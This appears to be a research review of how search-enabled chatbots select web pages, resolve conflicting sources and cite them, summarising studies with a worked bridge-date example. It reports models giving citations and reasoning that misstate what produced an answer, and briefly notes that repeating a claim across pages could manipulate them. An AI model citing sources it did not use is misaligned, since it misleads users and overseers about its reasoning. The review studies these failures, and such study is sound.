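| Presentation of the social media claim | Average change in preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different accounts | 33.9 |
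| One table that names both accounts | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from the same account | 30.0 |

When two tables gave the social media version, all 13 models switched to it, even if both tables came from one account and the second added no evidence. When two accounts were behind a single table, the models still preferred the government's version. The number of copies mattered far more than the number of independent sources, so someone could exploit this weakness by publishing the same claim many times.

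In the bridge example, then, two copies of the newspaper's article in the search results could count for more than they should. The experiment repeated whole tables word for word, so the comparison holds only if the pages are nearly identical. It did not test pages that give the same year in different words.

An instruction to assess the sources and ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. The researchers then trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without the repetition. They kept an unchanged copy as the teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to minimise

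0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D measures how much two sets of answer probabilities differ. The first term preserves the model's ordinary preferences, and the second trains it to answer as though each table had appeared only once.

The training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 to 9.6 points, or 79.2%, when a government source competed with unattributed information. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. The benefit extended to government and social media sources, although the training examples used only newspapers and private individuals. But the result comes from one small model choosing between tables. The method also preserves whatever preferences the teacher model had, even though an institution can be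 wrong in a dispute with a lone witness. Schuster and colleagues do not argue that governments should rank first.

### Statistics that cannot be right

A careful reader would judge a source by the evidence it presents as well as by its name. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models do this. They wrote workplace message threads in which four sources give different estimates of one number, then asked six models, including three versions of Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for their best estimates.

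One thread concerned the share of customers that a company keeps. In one version, an analyst puts it at 49%, based on 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. Such an interval gives the range within which the true figure plausibly lies. For a simple sample of that size, its half-width should be about

1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 2400) ≈ 0.02

or two percentage points. The analyst's interval extends only 0.03 points either way, which is impossibly narrow for the data described.

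Pradhan and Goley measured how far the model's estimate moved from the other sources towards the analyst:

index = (estimate − consensus) / (analyst's figure − consensus)

An index of 0 means that the model stayed with the consensus, and 1 that it adopted the analyst's figure. In one trial the other sources averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that the interval looked suspicious, but still gave the analyst significant weight and settled on 52% to 55%. Taking the midpoint of 53.5, the index is

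(53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82) = −28.5 / −33 ≈ 0.86

So the model moved 86% of the way towards a source whose statistics it had just questioned.

A sound description of the method gave a lone analyst a great deal of influence over the models, even without statistics. Adding valid statistics increased that influence, and adding impossible ones instead produced about 74% of the same increase, averaged over the models and three subjects. However, an analysis that used technical jargon unsuited to the task had little more influence than a bare claim.

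The same models could often spot the false statistics when they saw only the analyst's message and were told to review it. All six also criticised every valid message in this test, so Pradhan and Goley counted only responses that identified the specific flaw. The average was 74%, but results varied widely between subjects, as these results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show. The last three columns give the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, averaged over different patterns of agreement. An equal share would be 25%.

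| Subject and flaw | Flaw identified in isolation | Method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention: interval too narrow | 100% | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Advertising returns: p-value too small | 7% | 77% | 87% | 88% |
| Disease prevalence: correlation too high | 97% | 76% | 84% | 88% |

For customer retention, the impossible interval did not increase the analyst's influence. The pattern was almost the same for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, but for the other three models the interval still increased it somewhat. An impossible interval should arguably lower trust in the whole analysis, and it did not. For advertising, Sonnet could rarely identify the flaw even in isolation, so that result shows a lack of knowledge more than a failure to use it. Disease prevalence provides the strongest evidence for Pradhan and Goley's claim, because Sonnet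 almost always recognised the flaw in isolation, but in the thread the false figure helped the analyst at least as much as a valid one.

How a source presented its analysis mattered far more here than who the source was. Giving the authority figure in the thread a senior role had almost no effect on the index, and disclosing conflicts of interest changed it by only 0.018 on average. Schuster and colleagues did find a preference for institutions, but their tables differed only in the value and the source, so the source label was the only clue to credibility. A label may matter much less when the texts differ in how rigorous they look, as real web pages do.

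### Signals of credibility inside the model

Pradhan and Goley also examined two open models, Qwen3 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B Think. They trained probes to read from the activations whether the analyst's method suited the task and whether the statistics were possible. They trained each probe on one subject and tested it on another to see whether the model represents these properties in a general way. A score of 0.5 means the probe does no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates the two kinds of message perfectly.

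The probe for suitable methods scored 0.83 for Qwen and 0.92 for Olmo, while the probe for possible statistics scored 0.52 and 0.56. Whether a statistic was possible was much easier to detect when the models read the analyst's message alone, with scores of 0.87 and 0.88. The researchers allowed for the signal pointing the opposite way for some pairs of subjects. The general signal that a statistic is wrong therefore seems to disappear when the models also read other sources.

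The sign that an interval is impossible may not disappear completely. A probe trained and tested only on customer retention still separated possible from impossible intervals in Olmo almost perfectly, with a score of 0.995. The probe might have relied on the unusual digits rather than on any sign that the interval was wrong. Either way, the activations contained information that distinguished the intervals, and the model made little use of it.

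To test which parts of the message affected the estimate, the researchers applied causal tracing, the corrupt-and-restore method of Meng and colleagues, to the analyst's description. In Qwen, the description had a strong effect through the lower layers, and the results were nearly identical for valid and impossible statistics. The effect was large when no other source supported the analyst's figure and close to zero when most of them did. Some of this drop is expected, since a persuasive description can change the estimate less when other sources already support the same figure.

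A further analysis estimated how much each component pushed the output towards the analyst. MLP blocks contributed four to eight times as much as attention heads. The components responded to unsuitable methods, but none in either group produced a correction when the statistics were impossible.

For the tracing, the researchers made the model write its estimate immediately, without a chain of thought. They found the same behaviour with reasoning switched on and off, which suggests that the early processing matters, but the tracing cannot show what happens during a long chain of thought.

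Pradhan and Goley also used the published stages of Olmo 3 to examine training. Between the first and last stages of post-training, the difference in influence between sound and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61 on the index, while the difference between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06. They suggest that published statistics are nearly always consistent, so models learn to treat analytical language as a sign of quality and have little reason to learn to check the numbers. They did not test this explanation by changing the training data.

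### Asking the model to be more careful

Pradhan and Goley tested three instructions to see whether asking models to check their sources would help. A general request to evaluate all sources critically had almost no useful effect. A request to verify that the statistics were consistent reduced the influence of impossible statistics in all six models, but it also reduced the influence of valid ones. The third instruction listed the checks that would expose the false figures, such as comparing the width of an interval with the sample size. This is more help than a model would realistically get, yet the models still did not reliably discount only the impossible statistics. With the list, Qwen gave more weight to both valid and impossible statistics.

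Pradhan and Goley conclude that such instructions produce blanket scepticism, but their figures are somewhat more encouraging for two models. With the list of checks, GPT-5.4's index fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics but only from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. With the simpler request to verify, Opus 4.5's index fell from 0.67 to 0.43 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.63 for valid ones. A developer could benefit from such an instruction but would have to test it on each model.

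Sometimes the best response is to report the disagreement instead of choosing a side. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues had models write short reports on 100 contentious subjects, using real web pages that disagreed. They broke each report into claims and counted those that some pages supported and others contradicted. With a plain request, 51.3% of GPT-5.4 Mini's claims were disputed in this way. With detailed rules about hedging and attributing disputed claims, its share fell to 50.2%, while Qwen3 32B's rose from 53.9% to 55.8%.

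The measure may penalise careful reports too heavily. If a model writes that the newspaper gives 1931 and the encyclopaedia gives 1932, the method can split this sentence into two claims and count both as contested. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call these results suggestive.

Telling a model which of its claims were in conflict and letting it answer again worked better. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 84.9% to 89.0%, while a general instruction to weigh the evidence raised it only to 86.8%. The gain for GPT-4.1 mini was just one point. The second attempt could also make an answer worse, as when a model relied on several official-looking pages and wrongly concluded that chewing gum is itself illegal in Singapore, where the ban covers only importing and selling it.

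### From average preferences to one answer

These experiments explain some patterns well enough for developers to predict them. For example, a developer can expect a second copy of a page to increase the page's influence, or a description of a careful method to make a lone source more persuasive. The steering experiments also identify parts of the mechanism, because changing those parts changes the answer. Both kinds of knowledge are much less useful for explaining why the chatbot gave a particular user "1932".

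One reason is that a model's average preference for one type of source may not change a given answer. Before its extra training, Gemma 3 4B favoured government sources over social media users by an average of only 3.4 percentage points. Suppose the model gives the social media user's version a probability of 0.70 when neither version has a source. If naming the sources shifts that probability towards the government's version by the average amount, it falls to about 0.67. The model still chooses the social media version, so nobody could tell from the answer that the preference existed.

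Several tendencies can also act at once. The model might favour the newspaper's date because it appears twice in the search results, but favour the encyclopaedia's date because it matches the one stored in its parameters. No experiment has measured how these effects combine, and the results of Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that the balance would change with the wording of the question. Schuster and colleagues tested 13 models, but not on a choice between a newspaper and an encyclopaedia.

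The test settings are also simpler than a deployed product. Schuster and colleagues read the probability of a single answer letter and did not let the models reason first. Pradhan and Goley tested commercial models with reasoning, but they could examine activations only in Qwen and Olmo. Anthropic and OpenAI could run the same analysis on their own models. Until someone does, the evidence about mechanism comes from different models than the evidence about how Claude and GPT-5.4 behave.

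A developer can learn more about a single answer by rerunning it with changes. They could swap the names on the two pages, so that the encyclopaedia appears to give 1931, or remove a duplicate of the newspaper's article. If swapping the names changes the answer from "1932" to "1931", the name mattered in this case, whatever the model's average preference. The developer would need to compare the probabilities of the two years or run each version many times, since identical runs can give different years. If the answer doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the encyclopaedia's name and the date's agreement with the model's parameters might each be enough to produce "1932".

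## How do chatbots with web search choose the pages they use?

The experiments on conflicting sources started with documents already in the context. In a chatbot with web search, a chain of programs first selects which pages enter the context. This stage is the easiest to explain because developers can save the output of nearly every step, such as the queries, the list of results and the text that the model received. They can also change one step and rerun the rest without retraining anything. However, learned components make several of the choices, and the saved records do not show the reasons for them.

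Suppose five web pages cover the bridge. The newspaper's archive, a council report and a local history society give 1931, while the encyclopaedia and a tourist website give 1932.

### Whether to search, and for what

A model starts a search by writing a request, which other software carries out. If the model writes no request, it receives no pages and answers from its parameters. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues examined about 14,000 conversations with older models. Gemini fetched no page for 34% of its answers, and GPT-4o fetched none for 24%.

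Newer evidence suggests that the decision to search depends largely on the question. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, put 651 questions about American home internet to a small ChatGPT model every day for 90 days. They used OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software query a model. They later reran the questions 13 times and recorded each search. When the model did not search during a rerun, 83.1% of the earlier answers to that question had no citations, compared with 7.1% when it did search.

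Models rarely search for the user's exact words. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data behind answers on the ChatGPT website. They asked 80 questions 20 times each with two fast versions, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant. No recorded query matched the user's question exactly. For questions in Chinese, about two-thirds of the runs searched only in English, so a Chinese-language page about a bridge in China might never come up. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a slower version that reasons first, sent almost 12 queries per answer. After the first round, more than half of its queries were limited to a particular website.

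The queries also change from one run to the next. In the reruns by Chen and Koudas, two runs on the same day shared only 2.7% of their queries and 15% of their cited pages.

A model's parametric knowledge can also influence its queries. Chen and Koudas asked the model, without search, which brands it would recommend. When the model later searched, it included a brand in its queries in 67% of cases if it had recommended that brand for the question, and in 11% if it had not. A model that would answer "1932" without search might put that year in its query and find mostly pages that give the same year, although the study did not test dates.

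### Fetching and ranking the candidates

The search software looks for matches in an index, a stored collection of pages that a crawler has visited. In the example, the newspaper's website blocks the crawler, so its archive is not in the index.

To rank the other four pages, many search systems use a neural network that turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings. The network's training gives texts with related meanings similar lists. A common measure of similarity is

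similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

where q is the query's list, d is the passage's list, q · d multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and |q| and |d| are the lengths of the lists as arrows. The highest possible score is 1. Real lists have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show how a page can drop out. Suppose a query about the opening year has the list (0.80, 0.60), and one about the inauguration ceremony has (0.28, 0.96). All the lists in this example have length 1.

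| Page | Its list | Score for "opening year" | Score for "inauguration ceremony" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Council report | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Tourist website | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Local history society | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.60 | 0.96 |

If the chatbot keeps three pages, it drops the history society's page with the first query. With the second, it ranks that page first and drops the tourist website's. If the model writes the first query, a developer can look up every score and see that the society's page came last. But the scores come from a trained network whose numbers have no labels such as "date" or "ceremony" that would explain why one passage is closer to the query than another.

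Chen and Koudas found that a page's position in ChatGPT's actual rankings correlated only weakly with its similarity to the queries in meaning (0.20, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and in shared words (0.08). The order must therefore depend mainly on signals that the researchers could not observe. OpenAI may know some of these signals very well, such as a rule that favours recent pages.

ChatGPT also does not simply follow Google's ranking. For the same queries, 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50, although about half came from websites that did appear there. According to an outside reconstruction described by Search Engine Land, an OpenAI system called "labrador" combines web results with news, academic papers, Reddit and YouTube. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Using SerpApi To Scrape Google Search Results* relays a report that OpenAI also bought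 Google results from a web-scraping company. A developer that buys results this way can record their order but cannot see the reasons for it.

### What the model reads and cites

The model often receives very little of a page's text. Resoneo (2026), a consultancy, captured more than 1,200 ChatGPT answers in July 2026 and found that the model usually received about three lines of stored text for a page. The model opened the page itself in roughly one case in 80. In the example, the stored lines from the council report describe the cost of the steel, but the opening date is on page 40, so the year is missing from the model's context.

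Pages with little readable text are at a disadvantage. Search Engine Land reports a small test in which ChatGPT often fetched both Reddit and YouTube but cited only Reddit, perhaps because YouTube results often lack a transcript. Jiang and colleagues found that 16.5% of cited excerpts in the GPT-5.3 setting had at least 500 characters, compared with 1.5% of uncited ones. They do not conclude that length itself causes citation, since longer excerpts may come from different kinds of sources.

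The model now has the encyclopaedia, the tourist website and a passage about steel. It answers "1932" and cites the encyclopaedia. Three of the five pages give 1931, but that year does not appear in the text the model received. Research on how models resolve conflicts between sources cannot explain this answer, because that text contained no conflict.

The model left out the tourist website at the last step, when it chose which pages to cite. In the reruns by Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. All 22,315 addresses it cited had appeared in its search results. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first, but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th.

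ChatGPT might cite top results more often because those pages are better, or because it is more likely to cite whatever comes first. To separate these explanations, Chen and Koudas gave models eight real sources for each of 100 questions and varied the order. ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60% of answers when that source came first and in 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited sources about equally often in every position. Position therefore explains part of ChatGPT's tendency to cite top results, and a developer could check whether it affected any single answer by shuffling the sources.

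Two ChatGPT answers that use the same query often cite different sets of websites. In *Ask Again* (2026), this happened in 64% of about 113,000 such pairs.

### Blocked crawlers and licences

Websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may use. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries through Google Search, Gemini and AI Overviews, the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. They found 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and the New York Times, that Google Search and AI Overviews each retrieved for at least 20 queries but Gemini never cited. The reason is that all 21 block Google-Extended in robots.txt, which is how a website refuses to let Google use its content to train Gemini or support Gemini's answers.

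AI Overviews are harder to explain. Blocking Google-Extended does not affect their access to a website, yet they were also less likely than ordinary search to retrieve websites that block it, even after Grossman and colleagues controlled for popularity and subject. This does not show that Google penalises these websites, because they may differ in some other way, such as having more paywalls.

A licence can give a chatbot access to pages it could not otherwise use, and may also make those pages more prominent. The Decoder reports a comparison by Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues of ChatGPT's website and its API. Two news sites owned by Axel Springer, a German publisher that licenses content to OpenAI, supplied about 13% of references on the website and 2% through the API. The difference could reflect a preference for licensed content on the website, but the website and the API differ in other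 ways too, so the comparison cannot isolate the licence's effect.

### Can outsiders reproduce the choice?

Jiang and colleagues tested whether Google search results or OpenAI's API could stand in for the ChatGPT website. For each of the 80 questions, they collected up to five pages of Google results and 20 API answers within three days of the website's answers. The table gives the share of the website's cited sources that each substitute recovered.

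| Substitute | Exact pages, GPT-5.3 | Exact pages, GPT-5.5 | Websites, GPT-5.3 | Websites, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google results | 9.4% | 6.4% | 26.1% | 22.8% |
| Pages the API cited | 12.3% | 13.0% | 23.3% | 23.9% |
| All pages the API listed | 22.9% | 22.5% | 38.3% | 38.1% |
| Google results and all API pages | 28.3% | 26.2% | 50.3% | 48.7% |

Even together, the substitutes missed nearly three-quarters of the cited pages. Chance explains some of the misses, since more than 40% of the pages that ChatGPT's website retrieved for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs. Jiang and colleagues also count supporting pages that ChatGPT attaches to a citation but doesn't always display separately.

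A second comparison counted only the citations in the text of the answers. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 Instant 401 test questions through both the website and the API, three times each. On average, answers from the two shared 4% of their cited pages and 7% of their cited websites. The detailed figures from Chen and Koudas, which describe a small model behind an API, may therefore not hold for the ChatGPT that most people use.

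The pages cited by different companies' products overlap even less. *Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compared ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity on 15 questions about marketing software. In 84.9% of the comparisons, two products had no cited page in common. The sample is very small, and Tannenbaum works for a company that sells such software, but Grossman and colleagues also found low overlap on a much larger set of queries. On average, any two of Google's three services shared only 11% to 18% of the pages they returned between them for a query.

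The products also differ in how many sources they cite and what kinds. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots. ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 sources per answer, and Gemini cited 7.3. Twenty-five websites received 23.8% of all citations, while 59.1% of websites received only one citation each. Of the sources it could read, a detector classified about 16% as AI-generated. The share was much higher for Copilot (27.8%) than for ChatGPT (7.3%). In a trial on websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text, the detector missed almost a third of the articles, so the true shares may be higher.

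### Why did ChatGPT stop citing Reddit?

Reddit supplied 3.83% of ChatGPT's citations from 18 July to 7 August 2026 and 0.52% from 14 to 17 August, according to Promptwatch, a company that tracks chatbot answers. Klonick and DiResta use this drop to show how a major source can lose its influence without public explanation, even though Reddit has a licensing deal with OpenAI.

On 8 August, ChatGPT changed how it searches. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, cites Promptwatch data showing many more searches limited to a single website. Searchable, another tracking company, found that the share of such queries rose from 0.2% to 18%, and that the share of answers that involved several queries rose from 2.0% to 57.2%. If ChatGPT now searches mainly the official websites of companies and agencies, it will find fewer Reddit threads.

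This explanation is plausible but unproven. The sharpest fall came on 14 August, six days after the change, but Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained* points out that timing alone does not establish the cause. Searchable could not tell whether ChatGPT had started searching more or only disclosing more of its searches. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that Promptwatch could not rule out a fault in its own data collection. Trackers also disagree about Reddit's share before the fall, and 97th Floor, a marketing agency, lists estimates of 3.83%, 4.5% and 16.7%.

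Tannenbaum offers a useful way to divide the problem:

P(cited) = P(reaches the model) × P(cited, if it reaches the model)

Someone who sees only a chatbot's citations cannot tell whether a source's citation rate fell because it reached the model less often or because the model cited it less often when it did. Suppose Reddit threads reach the model in 20% of runs and the model cites them in half of those, for a citation rate of 10%. The rate would fall to 1% if the threads reached the model in only 2% of runs, or if they still reached it in 20% but the model cited them in only 5% of those runs.

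If OpenAI kept the old version, it could run the same questions through both versions and find the step at which Reddit drops out. But if a newly trained ranking network were responsible, OpenAI could identify the network from the logs without learning why it scores Reddit lower.

### A source that stopped updating

A page can also go out of date while every step of the search works normally. Grokipedia is an encyclopaedia that a language model writes for Elon Musk's company xAI. DiResta and Robertson found that Grokipedia had stopped reviewing corrections without announcing it (*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*, they checked 34,519 pages and found 13,002 suggested corrections waiting and no decisions in the previous three months.

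Klonick and DiResta cite an estimate that AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. A chatbot's log would show that it fetched a Grokipedia article today, but not that nobody had reviewed its corrections since April. The developer may not know this either, though it could compare old and new copies of many articles. Even then, a lack of changes might not mean that reviews had stopped, because an article about a 1930s bridge could stay the same for years on a well-run website.

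### What outsiders cannot see and what developers do not know

Developers keep much of how their chatbots choose web pages secret, and they could reveal it by publishing their records. Even an engineer with access to all of those records could not explain the rest.

| Step | What the developer can save | What outsiders can see | What the records leave unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to search | The search request and its probability | Often only whether the answer has sources | Why the model did or did not search |
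| Writing queries | Every query | The queries, in some products | Why the model chose those words |
| Fetching candidates | The index, blocked pages and licence rules | Websites' published crawler rules | How an outside supplier chose its results |
| Ranking | Every score and cutoff | The order in OpenAI's API, but not in Gemini's | Why the network scored a passage as it did |
| Cutting to passages | The exact text the model received | Fragments, through reverse engineering | Little, if fixed rules make the cut |
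| Citing | All the sources and the final citations | The final citations | Why the model chose one page over another |

In the bridge example, the developer could fully explain to the newspaper why its archive was missing, because the newspaper's own crawler rule had kept it out. The developer could tell the history society only that its page scored 0.60, below the cutoff, and that another query would have put it first.

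A developer has to save the list of results and the passages when the chatbot answers, because the web and the index keep changing. Chen and Koudas compared how often ChatGPT cited different pages of the same website in successive two-week periods. Periods two weeks apart shared 40% of the variation, and periods ten weeks apart shared only 14%. Without the saved records, running the same question again in the autumn might not show why a chatbot answered "1932" in the summer.

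## Do a model's citations and explanations show what it used?

Most chatbot users see the answer, its citations and, in some products, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers, but they never see the search records. A model usually generates citations and chains of thought in the same way as the rest of its text, so they can give a plausible but false account of where an answer came from.

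Suppose the chatbot would answer "1932" from its parameters alone. A search brings up the encyclopaedia's page, which also gives 1932, and the chatbot cites it. The tourist can follow the link and confirm the date, but the chatbot would have given the same date without the page. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation. It defines a citation as faithful only if the document was in the model's context, supports the statement and causally affected it.

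Software can check in seconds whether a cited page exists, and a careful reader can judge whether it supports the claim. But nobody can tell from the answer and the page alone whether the page caused the model to make the claim.

### Does the page exist?

In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked every tool for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

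The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for xAI's Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, but only 15 of its answers contained any expression of doubt. Some tools linked to a copy of an article on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the original. Such a link works and may support the answer, but the newspaper that did the reporting doesn't get the credit or the visit.

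The Tow Center ran each query only once, and few people ask a chatbot to identify an excerpt. More recent studies of ordinary questions found far fewer invented links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked about 53,000 web addresses cited by ten models and research agents. When an address did not work, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. By this measure, 3% to 13% of the addresses each system cited had probably never existed, though some may have been real pages that the archive never saved.

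*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed real conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Only 1% to 2% of the links the chatbots cited were made up.

Dead links are also fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that checks whether an address works. The share of dead links in GPT-5.1's answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, and the other two also ended up below 1%. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, called the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

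### Does the page support the claim?

A working link can lead to a page that does not contain the claim. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Their system, SourceCheckup, splits each response into statements and uses a language model to compare each statement with the sources. According to Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, GPT-4's judgements agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

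Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one. If a response had five statements, each with an independent 70% chance of support, it would be fully supported only 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of the time. Just over half of the responses were fully supported, so the unsupported statements probably cluster in certain responses.

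Newer models still have this problem. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write research reports with citations. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Links that work | Pages on the right topic | Claims that the cited page supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
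| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who opened a link and glanced at the page would usually find the right subject, and might not notice that the specific fact was missing. But the last column may be too harsh. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the method applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the citation may not be meant to cover. The method also counts a claim as unsupported if the grading model is uncertain.

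More searching made the citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suggest that models confuse facts when combining many pages, but they did not measure the cause of the decline.

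A cited source may also support a claim only partly. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test built from unsolved biomedical research questions, checked 4,649 citations that three models made to real publications. The publication supported the claim in 37.4% of them and partly supported it in 46.7%. In the remaining 15.9%, the model had cited the wrong publication. That last figure was 10.6% when a second model did the grading, so the results depend somewhat on the grader.

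Sometimes the support for a claim is in a page that the answer does not cite. Amani and colleagues compared each claim in chatbot answers with every page that the search had returned. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in pages that the answer did not cite. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any of the pages and may have come from the model's parameters. These claims also scored lowest for accuracy.

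The uncited pages may well have supplied the claims they support, in which case their publishers lost credit. But a model could have learned the same facts in training. Comparing an answer with a page cannot show where a claim came from, whether or not the answer cites that page.

### Did the page cause the claim?

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model chooses citations by matching words. They used Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. After the model answered a question, they took a short phrase for which it had given a citation, such as "Emperor Penguin", and added it to another document that offered no evidence for the answer. Then they asked the question again.

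When the phrase was added on its own, without any factual context, the model cited the document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if the model had considered it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

The researchers planted the phrases to provoke errors, and the model could also have taken an answer from the right document and then cited the wrong one, so these results do not mean that 57% of the answers came from memory. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss looked inside a model with 8 billion parameters and found that it produces its citations by shallow rules that run in parallel with the process that produces the answer. If other models work this way, they can give a correct answer and a correct citation without either depending on the other.

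Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often cited claims come from the model's memory. They took a number or date that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. If the passages now give 1957 for the bridge, a model that still answers "1932" has used its memory, while one that answers "1957" has used the passages. The share of answers from memory is the same ratio that Longpre and colleagues used to study knowledge conflicts.

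In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 70 of 446 claims (15.7%) came from memory. For five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the share ranged from 1.2% to 13.3% and mostly rose with size. The four largest models tested gave citations for between 89% and 100% of their claims from memory, about the same as for claims from the passages. All of those citations for claims from memory were wrong, because the researchers had removed the original value from every passage.

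Such a test is easy to get wrong. At first, Abbas and colleagues edited the passages but not their titles, so the true year still appeared in headings like "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this lowered the share for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.7% to 8.2%. The share also depends on how far apart the true and false dates are. For the same model, it was 4.6% when they were two to five years apart and 16.3% when they were at least 120 years apart. It is reasonable to reject a date that puts a modern bridge in the wrong century, so smaller changes make a fairer test.

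In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, gave the false value from the edited passage but also stated the true one and said that the source seemed to be wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise the share of answers attributed to memory from 13.3% to 20.0%.

They also tried automatic support checkers, which did no better than chance at telling whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a page that agrees with its answer, so the page passes the check. This is a good explanation for ordinary searches but not for their own result, because the edited passages contradicted the claims from memory. The checkers must have missed the contradiction. A better checker would detect it, but would still pass the encyclopaedia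 citation in the bridge example, where the page and the model's memory agree.

### Removing a page and asking again

To test a single citation, a developer can take the saved context, delete the cited page and run the model again. Editing the date on the page, as Abbas and colleagues did, is an alternative. The two tests can give opposite results for the same page, as these invented probabilities show:

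| Encyclopaedia page in the context | Probability of "1932" | Probability of "1957" |
|---|---|---|
| Original, gives 1932 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Deleted | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Edited to give 1957 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

Deleting the page lowers the probability of "1932" by only 0.03, so the model hardly needed the page to give that answer. But editing the page changes the answer almost every time, so the model does follow the page when it contradicts the model's memory. In the original run, the page and the parameters both supported 1932. There may be no single correct answer to which of them produced it, for the same reason that there is no single correct way to divide credit among ten training documents that agree.

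Deleting a page also shortens the context, and Fouilhé and colleagues found that merely adding irrelevant text can change an answer. A careful test would therefore replace the page with an unrelated one of the same length. If several pages give the same date, the developer has to remove them all at once.

*ProvenAI* (2026) describes a removal test on a question about whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents that the test's creators had marked as the evidence, so a citation check alone would have given the response a perfect score. The researchers then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the set of citations. This is only one example, and a change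 in the citations is weaker evidence of influence than a change in the answer.

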